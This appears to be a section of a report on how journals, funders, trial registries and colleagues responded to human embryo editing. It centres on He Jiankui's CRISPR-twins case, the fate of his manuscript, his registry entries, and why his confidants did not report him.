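Campbell pointed out that, because regulations differ, a test of local compliance could lead *Nature* to publish a paper from one country and reject the same work from another. The journal might also publish a company's experiment that it would refuse from a government-funded laboratory. The test has some merit, because editors can check compliance with local experts and need not regulate the whole world. But it does not stop researchers from moving to a permissive country to pass. To refuse a paper on a child whose genome was edited legally, the editors would have to rely on safety and public debate, where they have much more discretion.

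Campbell wanted to keep that discretion. He said editors might have to go beyond a field's consensus, and cited a similar case at *Nature*. A US biosecurity board had at first advised against publishing in full some experiments that gave the H5N1 bird flu virus new abilities. *Nature* decided to publish everything, and Campbell said it might well have done so even if the board had not changed its advice. Such independence is usually a virtue in an editor, but it makes refusal harder to predict and therefore a weaker deterrent.

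### Junjiu Huang's paper

Huang's team at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou tried to repair the gene behind beta thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. To head off ethical objections, they used embryos that two sperm had fertilised, which cannot develop into a baby. Scientific American's *Human Embryo Editing Sparks Epic Ethical Debate* reports that the researchers injected 86 embryos, of which 71 survived, and tested 54. CRISPR had cut the intended gene in 28 of these, and only 4 contained the replacement DNA. It had also made many off-target changes. Huang stopped because he thought the technique was too immature.

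*Nature* and *Science* both rejected the paper. Huang said their reasons were partly ethical, but both journals declined to comment for Scientific American's *Chinese Scientists Genetically Modify Human Embryos*. MIT Technology Review reports that the Western biologists who reviewed the paper called the work sloppy. Campbell's account also casts some doubt on the ethical explanation. If his journals had rejected germline papers only for technical failings or breaches of local rules, and Huang had complied with Chinese law, *Nature*'s reason was presumably technical.

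The paper appeared on 18 April 2015 in *Protein & Cell*, a much less prominent journal that Springer published jointly with an affiliate of China's education ministry, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. Critics alleged that the journal had accepted it within two days. In Gizmodo's *Journal Defends Its Publication Of Controversial Human Embryo Study*, the editor-in-chief replied that the journal had sent the paper for scientific review, consulted experts on ethics, and had Huang's team revise it. A Springer representative added that the review went quickly partly because the team had handed over the comments from *Nature* and *Science* and revised the paper to address them. The two journals' reviewers had therefore helped Huang publish elsewhere. Springer also said the journal had checked the donors' consent forms, the university's approval and compliance with Chinese law.

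In *Urgency to rein in the gene-editing technology*, the managing editor of *Protein & Cell*, Xiaoxue Zhang (2015), defended publishing the study as "the sounding of an alarm" and denied that doing so endorsed or encouraged such work. Gizmodo found this suspicious, arguing that everyone already knew the technique was not ready for making babies. That seems too harsh, because nobody had published data on editing human embryos before, and Huang's poor results gave people who wanted a halt better evidence. George Daley, who would later argue for a pathway to clinical use, called the study a "cautionary tale".

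The refusals denied Huang a paper in a leading journal, but *Nature*'s news staff, who work separately from the editors who select research, still named him among ten people who mattered in 2015. Other researchers continued to edit embryos. In late 2018 the reporter for MIT Technology Review found ten papers on embryos edited in the laboratory, eight of them from China, and noted that people had hailed an American one in 2017 as a "breakthrough". Huang told the reporter that he had had "no idea what the reaction would be", so the prospect of refusal could not have deterred him. The field soon came to encourage embryo editing research.

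The Future of Life Institute's *Chinese scientists report unsuccessful attempt to selectively edit disease gene* nevertheless found the rejections encouraging, arguing that if the top journals could coordinate on this, they might do so on other risky research. But two journals can reject the same weak paper without coordinating. He Jiankui's manuscript was a better test, because his project broke a rule that the summit had published three years earlier.

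### The journey of He Jiankui's manuscript

MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) relies largely on unnamed sources to trace the manuscript. By about 19 November 2018, He Jiankui's team had sent *Nature* a paper, "Birth of Twins After Genome Editing for HIV Resistance". Three people said the editors at first thought it worth sending to reviewers. *Nature* required authors to register clinical trials, and He's late registration led a reporter to the project on 25 November. The next day the editors cancelled the review. According to someone copied on part of the correspondence, they explained that He's university had denied knowing about the work.

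In the meantime he presented much of the manuscript's data to scientists at the Hong Kong summit on 28 November, with nearly two million people watching online. That day his publicist, Ryan Ferrell, asked bioRxiv, a website where biologists share drafts before peer review, whether it would post the paper. Its editors replied that they needed 48 hours and might reject anything illegal or unethical. "You have to draw a line somewhere," one of them, Richard Sever, said later. The editors never heard back from Ferrell.

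By 3 December the manuscript was under review at *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, and one source said the journal had asked for it. *JAMA*'s editor, Howard Bauchner, would not discuss submissions but thought embryo editing "should move ahead". The Harvard geneticist George Church, one of the reviewers, said the paper had 11 reviewers, about three times the usual number. Church could not tell whether the hospital that approved the experiment was the one where the twins were conceived and born, and in January Chinese state media reported that the ethics certificate was fake. Church said *JAMA* rejected the paper that month, though MIT Technology Review also heard that the review might be continuing in some form. Three years after the births, the podcast *The CRISPR children, episode 1* reported that the work had still not appeared in a journal or on a preprint server.

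The leading journals did not publish He Jiankui's work, but he could not have predicted how they would reach that outcome. *Nature* held a manuscript announcing the birth of edited twins for about a week and seems to have dropped it only after his university disowned it. The editors may well have refused it eventually, since sending a paper to reviewers does not mean accepting it, and *Nature* normally checked ethics and science at the same time. In 2018 it had also begun requiring ethics statements for papers on human embryos and consulting an ethicist on the most sensitive ones, according to Royal Society Te Apārangi, New Zealand's science academy. But the known reasons for the journals' refusals were a university's denial and doubtful approvals, and the next scientist to attempt this may have a willing university and genuine approvals.

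Journals also control only part of the credit for such a notorious experiment. He Jiankui will be known for the first edited children whether or not a journal publishes his work. Refusing to publish a more routine result, such as the birth of the fifth or tenth edited child, might deny a researcher a larger share of the credit.

### The dispute over publishing unethical data

Keeping the paper out of journals also kept other scientists from studying its faults. Kiran Musunuru, a gene editing specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, was one of the few who had read it, because the Associated Press had shown him a copy. In MIT Technology Review's *We need to know what happened to CRISPR twins Lulu and Nana* (2019), he explains that the data showed mosaicism in both embryos and in one twin's placenta. The manuscript did not mention this mosaicism, which means the girls may have no protection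 from HIV. The team had tested only a few of the 200 to 300 cells in each embryo, so the untested cells could carry harmful off-target changes.

Musunuru wanted the paper made public. Committees at WHO and the national academies were writing standards without access to the only existing clinical data. In Russia, the biologist Denis Rebrikov said he could edit embryos safely, and the authorities there could not compare his plans with He Jiankui's mistakes. Musunuru also argued that secrecy mainly preserved He's chance of publishing in a journal, and that scientists did not owe him that courtesy.

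In December 2019 MIT Technology Review released excerpts with critical comments from experts, and Musunuru included some in a book. An editorial in *Nature Biotechnology*, *When the world needs to know* (2020), objected that readers had learned little new and that printing 52 letters of DNA from each embryo without fresh consent ignored the twins' privacy. Musunuru could have sent the manuscript to regulators in confidence. The editorial also passed on a suggestion to publish ethically compromised work, with the sensitive parts removed, on Retraction Watch, a site that tracks problems in scientific publishing.

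Church worried that publishing the paper could set a precedent for work with "less-than-ideal human-subjects approval". Bauchner feared that valid findings might stay hidden because of how researchers had obtained them. He pointed out that doctors had once considered some now ordinary treatments unethical.

MIT Technology Review polled a dozen experts, who all opposed publishing the manuscript in a scholarly journal but wanted to read it. These positions are consistent, because a journal also gives the author credit, and someone else can release the information without doing so. Critics do roughly this when they release annotated excerpts. The editorial was right about privacy, though, when it noted that Musunuru could have hidden the DNA letters and still shown the extent of the mosaicism. Confidential copies would have helped regulators but not the laboratories that might make the same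 mistakes, so a redacted public version seems the best of these options.

### Harsher proposals and the current rules

After the births, some ethicists wanted journals to go much further. Greely proposed that journals refuse any paper with He Jiankui as an author, and that journals and funders put him on public blacklists. Greely admitted that organised shunning could turn into something like McCarthyism, and thought each scientist should decide whether to deal with He Jiankui.

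The bioethicist Caplan (2019), in *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*, wanted to bar researchers from presenting at scientific meetings unless they had first published or posted their methods, data and evidence of ethical compliance. That rule would have kept He Jiankui off the stage in Hong Kong. Caplan also wanted peer-reviewed papers to leave out the names of researchers and their institutions when citing work that broke the rules. This would directly limit the credit researchers receive, but it would do little to someone already famous. Caplan also proposed boycotting a country's germline work at conferences if it did not meet ethical standards. That would have hurt researchers who followed the rules too, including the Chinese scholars who were pressing for better oversight.

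The written rules are still milder than any of this. Palgrave belongs to Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*. Palgrave's policy, *Research involving human embryos, gametes, and stem cells*, lists the same considerations that Campbell gave in 2015. Higher Education Press' *Editorial policy* had the same wording in August 2026. Both policies encourage authors to follow the 2016 guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), the field's main professional society.

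The society has since replaced those guidelines. The 2016 edition listed heritable editing among "prohibited" activities. In 2021 the society split that category and moved heritable editing into a new group, "currently not permitted". *Heritable human genome editing is 'currently not permitted'*, a journal article that discusses the change, notes that no clear line separates the two groups. ISSCR (2025) revised only the section on embryo models, which are structures grown from stem cells that imitate embryos.

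ISSCR's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025) says that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo for now, but that there may be valid reasons to do so once researchers have resolved the safety and ethical problems. The prohibited category is now reserved for practices such as reproductive cloning. Journals that still point to the 2016 edition are therefore recommending a stricter rule than the society's current one, probably because they haven't updated their pages.

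The society relies on self-regulation to enforce its guidelines. Editors "may request" a statement that authors followed them or an equivalent, and funders "should pledge" to follow them. A researcher who read these documents would learn that experts disapprove of heritable editing, but could not be sure that every leading journal would refuse a paper reporting it. The journals could easily remove this doubt by jointly announcing that they will publish no report of a pregnancy from an edited embryo while the rule stands, whatever local law permits. They would also need to say what they would do with safety data from such a case, or they would face a repeat of the dispute over He's manuscript.

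### Public funders' refusals

Funders can act earlier than journals, because researchers need money before they begin. In late April 2015, days after Huang's paper appeared, NIH director Francis Collins announced that the agency would not fund any use of gene editing in human embryos. BioNews put the agency's research funding at $30 billion and quoted Collins as saying that people viewed altering the germline for clinical purposes "almost universally as a line that should not be crossed". The agency's grants policy, *Human Embryo Research and Cloning Ban*, still included the refusal in 2026.

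The ban is much broader than the scientists' own rule, because it covers laboratory work that the summits encouraged, including experiments on embryos that could never develop. When *Nature*'s reporters asked about Huang's study, NIH replied that it "would likely conclude it could not fund such research", according to Scientific American. Much of the ban was outside Collins's control. The AAMC, an association of American medical schools, noted that he cited existing prohibitions, including Congress's Dickey-Wicker amendment, which bars federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos.

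A funder can have power even over work done abroad if the scientist depends on its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an early form of gene therapy on the bone marrow cells of two patients with thalassaemia, one in Israel and one in Italy. An ethics board had turned down his plan. Caplan records that Cline lost all his US federal research funding, and Greely writes that his career never recovered.

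NIH has less of this power over embryo editing. At the time of Asilomar, it funded the research and could attach conditions to its grants, but it refuses to fund embryo editing and so has no grants in that field to attach conditions to. It can still threaten the other grants of a scientist who edits embryos with private money, as it threatened Cline's, but it can't do this to a laboratory or company that never had any. Caplan thinks people who worry about private money misunderstand what motivates researchers. He is probably right about academics who want grants and invitations, but less so about investors.

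American embryo editing has continued with money from other sources, according to The Nature Institute. The law already kept federal money out of most embryo research, and Collins's announcement confirmed that this would not change for CRISPR, so it would be too strong to say that the announcement drove the work into private hands. In 2017 an international group of genetics organisations called for public funding of gene editing research but opposed, for the time being, using edited embryos to start pregnancies, according to The Verge's *Editing human embryos is okay*. That combination would have given governments more say over how scientists do the work.

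Suppliers can also attach conditions, but He Jiankui's dealings with one show the limits of doing so. In 2016 he asked the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts that holds an important CRISPR patent, for rights to use the tool in people. The institute declined because it had already sold those rights to a company, but it sold him a licence to market CRISPR's main ingredients. A Broad official told MIT Technology Review that all the institute's agreements forbid changing the human germline. The institute could have sued him for breaking that term, but only after learning of the breach.

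In June 2026 the geneticist Dieter Egli of Columbia University and academic and industry collaborators reported using base editing in human embryos. They started no pregnancy, so they stayed within the rule. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, they released the results on bioRxiv, where other laboratories could read them before any journal editor had decided whether to publish.

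## Registering trials

Journal editors see a manuscript only after the experiment, but they can refuse to publish clinical trials that weren't registered beforehand. A trial registry is a public database where researchers describe a trial before the first patient joins, including what they will do, to whom, and who is paying. Under this rule, a researcher who plans to break another rule must either register on time, when somebody could still stop him, or stay silent and give up the paper. This works only if editors enforce the deadline and somebody reads the registry.

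### The medical journals' rule of 2005

Medical journals introduced the requirement to solve a different problem. Researchers and drug companies tended to publish trials that favoured a treatment and leave the others unpublished, so doctors saw mostly the favourable evidence. In September 2004 the 11 journals of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), among them *JAMA* and *The Lancet*, announced in *Clinical Trial Registration* that they would consider a trial that began enrolling after 1 July 2005 only if its researchers had registered it by the time the first patient enrolled. Researchers whose trials were already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register them. The registry had to be free to read, searchable, open to all researchers and run by a non-profit body, with some check that the data were valid. The editors knew of only one registry that qualified,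 the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov.

American law already required researchers to register some trials, but in mid-2004 the US Food and Drug Administration found that companies had registered only 66% of the trials they were supposed to, according to *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*. After the editors' announcement, submissions of cancer trials rose about tenfold between April and September 2005. The number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose 73%, from 13,153 on 20 May to 22,714 on 11 October. Part of this increase was a backlog of older trials, but the timing closely fits the editors' deadlines. Worldwide, researchers registered 3,294 trials in 2004 and 23,384 in 2013, though later laws probably account for some of that growth.

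The journals therefore achieved what a legal requirement had not, presumably because companies need papers in leading journals to persuade doctors to prescribe their drugs. In late 2015 the bioethicist Christopher Thomas Scott, in *Exploring the Future of Gene Editing*, cited the rule as a prominent example of journals acting together successfully and a model for restraining embryo editing. He argued that researchers would have little incentive to do work they could never publish.

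The comparison is a bit generous because, under the 2005 rule, companies disclosed trials they were allowed to run. A company that complied gave its competitors some information and carried on. A scientist who registers a forbidden pregnancy in advance will probably lose the whole project and so has a much stronger reason to stay silent.

The rule has since become stricter. The current version, in ICMJE's *L. Clinical Trials*, requires registration by the time the first patient consents, and covers small early safety trials, which the 2004 statement had exempted. It gives several purposes for registration, such as preventing selective reporting and telling patients which trials they might join, and says that registering a trial when the paper is submitted "meets none of these purposes". Editors may make exceptions, but these should be rare, and the journal should publish the reasons.

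### How registration exposed He Jiankui

He Jiankui's registry entry dated his trial from 7 March 2017 to 7 March 2019, according to Caixin Global's *Researcher Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment* (2018). The Chinese Clinical Trial Registry tells researchers to register before they recruit anyone. He Jiankui recruited couples, edited embryos and started pregnancies without registering first, and the twins were born in October 2018.

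He then needed to register the trial because he wanted to publish in *Nature*, which required authors to register any human trial before submitting a manuscript. MIT Technology Review reports that he registered it retrospectively on 8 November, in an entry that claimed ethics approval and included some of the twins' genetic data.

A reporter at MIT Technology Review found the documents and published *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* on 25 November 2018. The documents described a plan to edit embryos and transfer them to the uterus, and included genetic tests on fetuses as late as 24 weeks. One fetus appeared to be mosaic. The reporter could not tell whether a child had been born, and He Jiankui did not answer when asked. Within hours of publication, He announced the twins in online videos, and the Associated Press released a report it had been preparing with his cooperation.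 The same week, BioCentury's *Trial registry shows He targeting PCSK9 in human embryos* described a second retrospective entry by He, for work on a different gene.

The registry never accepted the entry on the twins. Caixin reports that the registry told the applicants on 8 November that the trial did not meet its requirements, and that by 28 November they had still not answered questions about ethics review, consent, design and funding. *China Gene-Editing Scientist's Project Rejected For WHO Database* (Wei, 2018) gives 8 November only as the date of the upload. The registry said it rejected the entry because the applicants could not provide data on individual participants. On either account, the entry was public online while the registry still had doubts about it. If the registry had kept entries hidden until it had checked them, the reporter would not have found this one there.

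A journal's registration requirement thus led a secretive scientist to publish evidence against himself, in a country where the journal had no authority. But he was going to reveal the births anyway. He had hired a publicist, given his manuscripts to the Associated Press and accepted a place on the programme in Hong Kong. Registration probably brought the news forward by days or months and prevented him from choosing when it came out. It may also have prevented further pregnancies, since the trial was due to run until March 2019 and the Chinese government stopped his work after the story broke.

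The requirement did not prevent the births, because he had no reason to register until he had something to publish. As MIT Technology Review describes *Nature*'s condition, a scientist could meet it by registering shortly before submission. The ICMJE rule is meant to close this gap, but *JAMA*, whose editor had signed the 2004 statement, sent He's manuscript to reviewers despite the late registration. A scientist who followed the case could reasonably conclude that a journal might overlook late registration if the result was important enough.

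Journals could instead refuse to publish any trial that was registered late. That would give researchers more reason to register early, but it would also remove the reason He Jiankui had to register at all. The next scientist to secretly start a pregnancy with an edited embryo might leave no public record, and the field would depend on colleagues to report it. Refusal still seems the better policy, because a late registration may appear only after the child is born.

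### The WHO registry

WHO formed an expert committee on genome editing after He Jiankui's announcement. At its first meeting, in March 2019, the committee asked for a registry of planned and ongoing research and regarded failure to register as "a fundamental violation of the principle of responsible stewardship of science". That summer, according to MIT Technology Review, an expert panel proposed that journals refuse papers from unregistered projects. WHO launched the Human Genome Editing Registry in August 2019.

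Despite its name, researchers can't register a trial with WHO's Human Genome Editing Registry. *Human Genome Editing Registry* (2020), a WHO page of questions and answers, explains that they register with a national or regional registry, which passes its entries to WHO's general database of trials. A filter then picks out entries containing words such as "CRISPR" or "gene editing". The WHO registry therefore leaves out any trial that nobody registered elsewhere or whose description lacks the keywords.

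WHO admits that the filter can miss trials and pick up irrelevant ones. *Individualized and Platform-Designated Gene-Editing Studies in the Registered Clinical Record* (Li and Li, 2026) reports both problems in a search of ClinicalTrials.gov with similar keywords. Li and Li retrieved 212 records and discarded 64, including one on a malaria parasite engineered with CRISPR and one on gene-edited food. They also found a cell therapy whose entry did not mention editing, although another entry described the same product as base-edited. Someone who wanted to hide a trial from the filter could leave out such terms deliberately.

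WHO planned the registry in two phases. The first covers clinical trials of somatic and heritable editing, though WHO stresses that listing a heritable trial would not mean endorsing it. The second would add laboratory research on embryos, and on eggs, sperm and their precursors used to make embryos, even if nobody intends a pregnancy. In mid-2026, WHO's *Human Genome Editing Registry* page still called the first phase a pilot and described the second as a future step. The registry therefore does not yet cover experiments like Egli's base editing of embryos. The committee recommended in 2021 that scientists set up a separate registry for such work with WHO's support, but it had no host for one.

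Treatment given outside a trial can also go unregistered. In February 2025, doctors in the United States gave an infant with a rare metabolic disease a base-editing therapy designed for his particular mutation. They used expanded access, a legal route for giving an unapproved treatment to a single patient. Li and Li searched the registry and found no record of the case. The case was not secret, and the edit was somatic, but a clinic that sold embryo editing to parents would probably call its work treatment too.

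WHO's pages on the registry don't give a total number of trials. Li and Li counted 148 gene-editing studies on ClinicalTrials.gov alone in September 2026. *Looking for the latest gene-editing clinical trials?*, a list that the trade publication CRISPR Medicine News compiles by hand, had about 250 in February 2025, but it uses a broader definition that includes RNA editing. The WHO registry should have trials numbering in the low hundreds, if its filter works.

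WHO disclaims responsibility for the accuracy and completeness of the entries on *Human Genome Editing (HGE) Registry*, the page through which users reach the data. In 2021 the committee wanted a small group of experts to monitor the registry regularly, and a review of all its recommendations to begin within three years. It also warned against giving WHO tasks without the money to carry them out. The pilot phase has lasted nearly seven years, which suggests the warning was justified.

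The registry has no penalties of its own. In *Establishing Standards for Gene Editing* (2019), Hong asked what would happen to a researcher who failed to register, and noted that WHO seemed likely to rely on journals and funders for enforcement. A privately funded scientist who doesn't want to publish can ignore both. WHO's committee conceded that making all studies public would not necessarily stop unprincipled scientists, according to Medical Xpress' *UN calls for global database of human gene editing research* (2021).

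### How complete the entries are

*Inadequate reporting quality of registered genome editing trials* (Jurić, Zlatin and Marušić, 2022) is the best test of the registry's contents. On 12 November 2020, the researchers collected every trial in the WHO registry and added trials from two published reviews. They had 81 trials after removing duplicates, laboratory studies and other ineligible records. Two of the researchers independently extracted the details of each trial, and in May 2021 they looked for published results.

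| What Jurić and colleagues checked | Trials, out of 81 |
|---|---|
| Missed by the WHO registry and found only in the reviews | 13 |
| Registered before the trial began | 55 |
| Gave the number or date of an ethics approval | 13 |
| Did not name the editing tool | 33 |
| Had results in a journal | 12 |
| Had posted results in a registry | 3 |

Few of the trials could have had results to publish, because most were still running and 58% were not due to finish until after May 2021. Researchers had registered about 68% on time, compared with 42% in an earlier study of some 10,500 randomised trials of all kinds. Six years later, Li and Li found a similar shortage of results in a small sample, in which 5 of the 23 studies completed more than a year earlier had posted any.

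The published trials also matched their registrations poorly. Secondary outcomes, the additional effects that researchers planned to measure, agreed in only 2 of the 12 trials. For one lung cancer trial, the registry listed no deaths, while the journal article reported that 11 of the 12 participants had died within two years as their tumours progressed.

Of the 81 trials, only He Jiankui's involved heritable editing, and the registry listed it as withdrawn. The study therefore shows how carefully researchers fill in the forms for permitted work, but it cannot show how many people do forbidden work without registering it.

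### Late, empty and misleading entries

Late registration is the easiest fault to spot, because anyone can compare a trial's registration date with its start date. WHO's *ICTRP search portal* also flags trials that researchers registered in advance. But this comparison can reveal a late entry only after the experiment has started, and it misses trials that have started but still aren't registered.

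Readers can also see when a field is empty or vague, but they can't tell whether it hides anything. Jurić and colleagues found no information about the investigators for nearly a third of the trials they studied, and no information about how the editing tool would get into the cells for about 80%. Journals can act on this, since ICMJE treats a registration with a missing or uninformative field as inadequate. This seems to have worked in 2005. Four drug companies had been entering nonspecific names for the treatments they were testing, and the share of such entries fell as the deadline passed.

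The field for ethics approval is harder to rely on. WHO notes that some registries list a trial without requiring ethics approval first. Researchers who do claim approval may have a fake certificate, as He Jiankui reportedly did. To catch a fake, the registry's staff would have to contact the ethics committee themselves.

Some clinics have gone further and used registries as advertising. WHO says unscrupulous stem cell clinics registered procedures they planned to sell, presenting them as properly approved trials. Patients with serious illnesses found them in an official database and took them for legitimate research. The registrations had a weak scientific rationale, no earlier laboratory or animal data, and little evidence that anyone would ever conduct a trial, but a desperate patient probably would not notice these signs as an expert would. A clinic offering embryo editing could do the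 same, using a system meant to restrain it to appear respectable.

WHO's committee recommended that the registry admit only trials with ethics approval. This would keep out many dubious clinics, but if anyone had checked He's certificate, a strict version of the rule would also have kept out his entry, which a journalist happened to find in 2018. The committee also proposed publicly flagging trials that fail the criteria, which would warn patients while keeping doubtful entries visible to reporters and regulators. Experts would need to review new entries regularly and quickly for this to work.

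## Reporting and punishing a violation

Editors and registry staff usually learn of a secret experiment only when the experimenter contacts them. Until then, a field depends on colleagues who hear about the work to warn someone who can stop it. He Jiankui's project is a good test of this informal policing, because dozens of people heard about it beforehand.

### He Jiankui's confidants

*The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (Cohen, 2019) reconstructed the project from interviews, messages and a video. On 10 June 2017, He Jiankui met two couples at his university, the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech), to explain the trial. The husbands had HIV, controlled by drugs, and a standard laboratory procedure would remove the virus from their sperm, so the children were in no danger of catching it from their fathers. He Jiankui proposed to disable the CCR5 gene in the embryos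 so that the children would resist infection later in life. Both couples agreed, and six more joined.

Two outsiders, Michael Deem and Yu Jun, sat in on the meeting. Deem, a professor at Rice University in Texas, had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate, and Yu was a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Yu told Cohen that he had not known of any plan to start pregnancies, and that he and Deem had been chatting about something else. The Associated Press reported, with Deem's cooperation, that Deem was present when potential participants gave their consent. His lawyers later denied that he had met anyone whose embryos He Jiankui edited.

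Ryan Ferrell, the project's publicist, listed about sixty people outside it who had known or suspected what was happening. Among them were business executives, a Nobel laureate and authors of the US academies' 2017 report. Cohen describes how several of them responded:

| When | Whom He Jiankui told | What he told them | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Steve Lombardi, a business consultant | He wanted to edit embryos and needed investors for "genetic medical tourism" | Urged him to deal with the ethics; sounded out investors |
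| January 2018 | Matthew Porteus, a Stanford paediatrician | An ethics panel had approved his trial | Spent at least half an hour telling him why it was wrong |
| April 2018 | Stephen Quake, his former supervisor at Stanford | A woman was pregnant | Congratulated him, having earlier advised against the experiment |
| April 2018 | Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised his company | The same | Objected, and asked not to be kept informed |
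| April 2018 | Bill Efcavitch, another adviser to the company | The same | Privately hoped the experiment would fail |
| Mid-2018 | Pei Duanqing, a stem cell scientist in Guangzhou | He had transferred edited embryos | Strongly criticised him, according to two unnamed sources |

Pei had helped write the 2017 report and organise the Hong Kong summit. If the two sources are right, one of the summit's organisers knew for months that somebody had broken its rule. Pei declined to discuss the matter with Cohen. Jennifer Doudna, another organiser, says she found out only that week, from an email with the subject line "Babies born".

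An earlier warning to the Chinese authorities would probably have had some effect, since they stopped the work soon after the news broke. It might have come too late for the twins, because Porteus heard about the trial only about three months before He Jiankui announced the twin pregnancy. It could more easily have prevented the third birth. *Human genome editing: how to prevent rogue actors* gives August 2019 as the expected date of that birth, so the pregnancy must have begun in late 2018, about half a year after he told his advisers about the first one.

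### Why nobody raised an alarm

Greely lists seven academics in the United States who had hints or direct knowledge of He Jiankui's plan. All seven say they discouraged him, and none told anyone else in advance.

Some of He Jiankui's confidants thought they had talked him out of his plan. Porteus says he left the matter there, "assuming that I had dissuaded him". He Jiankui's remarks at meetings made this easier to believe. In early 2017 he told a private meeting in California that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". That July, a month after recruiting his first couples, he urged a conference to go slowly. Cohen reported in *After last week's shock, scientists scramble to prevent more gene-edited babies* that William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist who met him several times, said he would have organised a meeting if he had sensed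 that He Jiankui was really trying to do it. Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, also found that confidants cited uncertainty about his intentions. That uncertainty convincingly explains the silence of people who had heard only about a plan, but not the silence of the advisers who knew about a pregnancy.

Porteus also told reporters that he had thought about alerting someone but did not know where to go. Greely takes this seriously and asks how a Stanford professor would even approach a university in Shenzhen. *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (Schaefer, Labude and colleagues, 2020) argues that the confidants had a responsibility to reveal the experiment, but agrees that it was unclear whom they should have told. Still, Porteus could have written to the summit's organisers or called a journalist,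 and he later said, "My regret is I didn't go public." Not knowing whom to tell explains even less about the Chinese confidants' silence. Pei ran an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and presumably knew which officials to call. He Jiankui also wrote in a text message, which Cohen's magazine *Science* obtained, that he had discussed the timing of his announcement with a "Mayor Xie". Two people close to He identified Xie as a deputy mayor of a Shenzhen district, which would mean that at least one official already knew about the experiment. The deputy mayor did not answer Cohen's questions.

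Confidentiality probably played some part. Scientists expect colleagues to keep unpublished work to themselves, so that they can discuss it without a rival publishing it first. Greely adds that a scientist who informs on a colleague will almost certainly ruin the relationship, and may be sued for libel and avoided by other colleagues. But none of the confidants Cohen quotes mentions a promise of secrecy. And because confidentiality exists to protect ideas, it seems a poor reason to stay silent about a risk to a child.

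The evidence that some confidants sympathised with He Jiankui is stronger. Quake's reply to the news of the pregnancy began, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" Lombardi was intrigued enough to approach several investors, though he thought CRISPR still too crude. John Zhang, who runs a fertility clinic in New York, met He Jiankui in August 2018 to discuss opening a clinic together in China. Zhang says he had nothing to do with the edited children and describes the talks as academic. Deem had the closest ties, since he was named as senior author on the manuscript sent to *Nature*, according to STAT's *American Scientist Played More Active Role In ‘CRISPR Babies’ Project* (2019). The Center for Genetics and Society's *Another profile of the CRISPR-babies guy* notes that The New Yorker also found leading scientists giving He Jiankui implicit and explicit support. The same profile reported that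 he misled the experts he consulted and heard only what he wanted to.

Sympathy doesn't explain Mello's silence, since he told He Jiankui that he was "risking the health of the child you are editing" and that the experiment met no real medical need. Efcavitch seems to have worried mainly about He Jiankui's career. Quake told him to go through the proper ethical procedures. All three advised him as one would advise a friend about a risky job, and left the decision to him. The best explanation for why those who knew of the pregnancy didn't report it is probably that they disapproved but did not think enforcing the rule was up to them.

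### Baltimore's verdict

After He Jiankui spoke in Hong Kong, David Baltimore told the audience that he saw "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community", which he blamed on too little openness. He later gave Cohen a different explanation, that "we had no authority to stop him". The second explanation fits the evidence better. The project was secret from the public and most of the field, but about sixty people knew about it or suspected it, and that did no good because none of them reported it to an authority.

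Richard Hynes, who helped write the 2017 report, conceded that self-regulation had not worked in this case, but thought it could be an important addition to government regulation. Three Chinese bioethicists reached much the same view in *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, calling self-regulation "necessary but not sufficient". They noted that He Jiankui had published none of his animal experiments, and wrote that if he had, others would have known to watch him.

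### The disputed ethics approval

The ethics committee at the Shenzhen HarMoniCare hospital should have caught He Jiankui's project before any colleague had to. His application, dated 7 March 2017, carried seven signatures. It promised children resistant to HIV, smallpox and cholera, and compared the work to the Nobel-winning invention of IVF. According to Cohen, the committee's chair was an administrator at the hospital who had once been a director of He Jiankui's DNA sequencing company.

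After the news broke, the hospital denied that the committee had met about the project and said it suspected that somebody had forged the signatures. The hospital had an obvious interest in denying involvement. Investigators in Guangdong province also accused He Jiankui of forging documents, but published no evidence. He then pleaded guilty to the forgery, according to The Rice Thresher's *Rice Ph.D graduate known as ‘CRISPR Baby’ scientist sentenced to three years* (2020), which cites the New York Times. The plea is the best evidence that the approval was fake, but it is not conclusive because the public never saw the court's reasoning.

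The approval for the trial may have been fake, in which case no independent reviewer examined the trial. If it was real, a former business associate led the review. Either way, He Jiankui could tell colleagues that he had permission, and none of them is known to have checked with the hospital.

### Who punished him

On the day He Jiankui announced the births, 122 Chinese scientists signed a statement condemning him, and hundreds more added their names in the following days. SUSTech fired him in January 2019, as Fortune (2023) reports, and he lost his position at the company he had founded.

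In December 2019 the Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two embryologists who had worked with him, Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou, also pleaded guilty and received lighter sentences. The court held that the three had knowingly broken Chinese regulations and ethical principles, and that none of them was qualified to work as a doctor. Chinese bioethicists complained in The Hastings Center's forum that the public knew of the sentence only from an ambiguous report by the state news agency. They also argued that He's crime went beyond practising medicine illegally. China has since passed laws that deal with heritable editing more directly.

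| Sanction | Who imposed it |
|---|---|
| Public condemnation | Scientists in China and abroad |
| No publication in a leading journal | Journal editors |
| End of the experiment | Chinese government |
| Dismissal | SUSTech, a public university |
| Prison and a fine | Court in Shenzhen |
| No academic post since his release | Universities |
| No valid passport | Chinese government, by his account |

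The state's sanctions therefore physically stopped him, while scientists mainly damaged his reputation. Scientists' disapproval probably helped lead to the official punishment, since the Chinese authorities could see that scientists in the field in China regarded him as an offender. But disapproval alone would have left him free to continue with private money.

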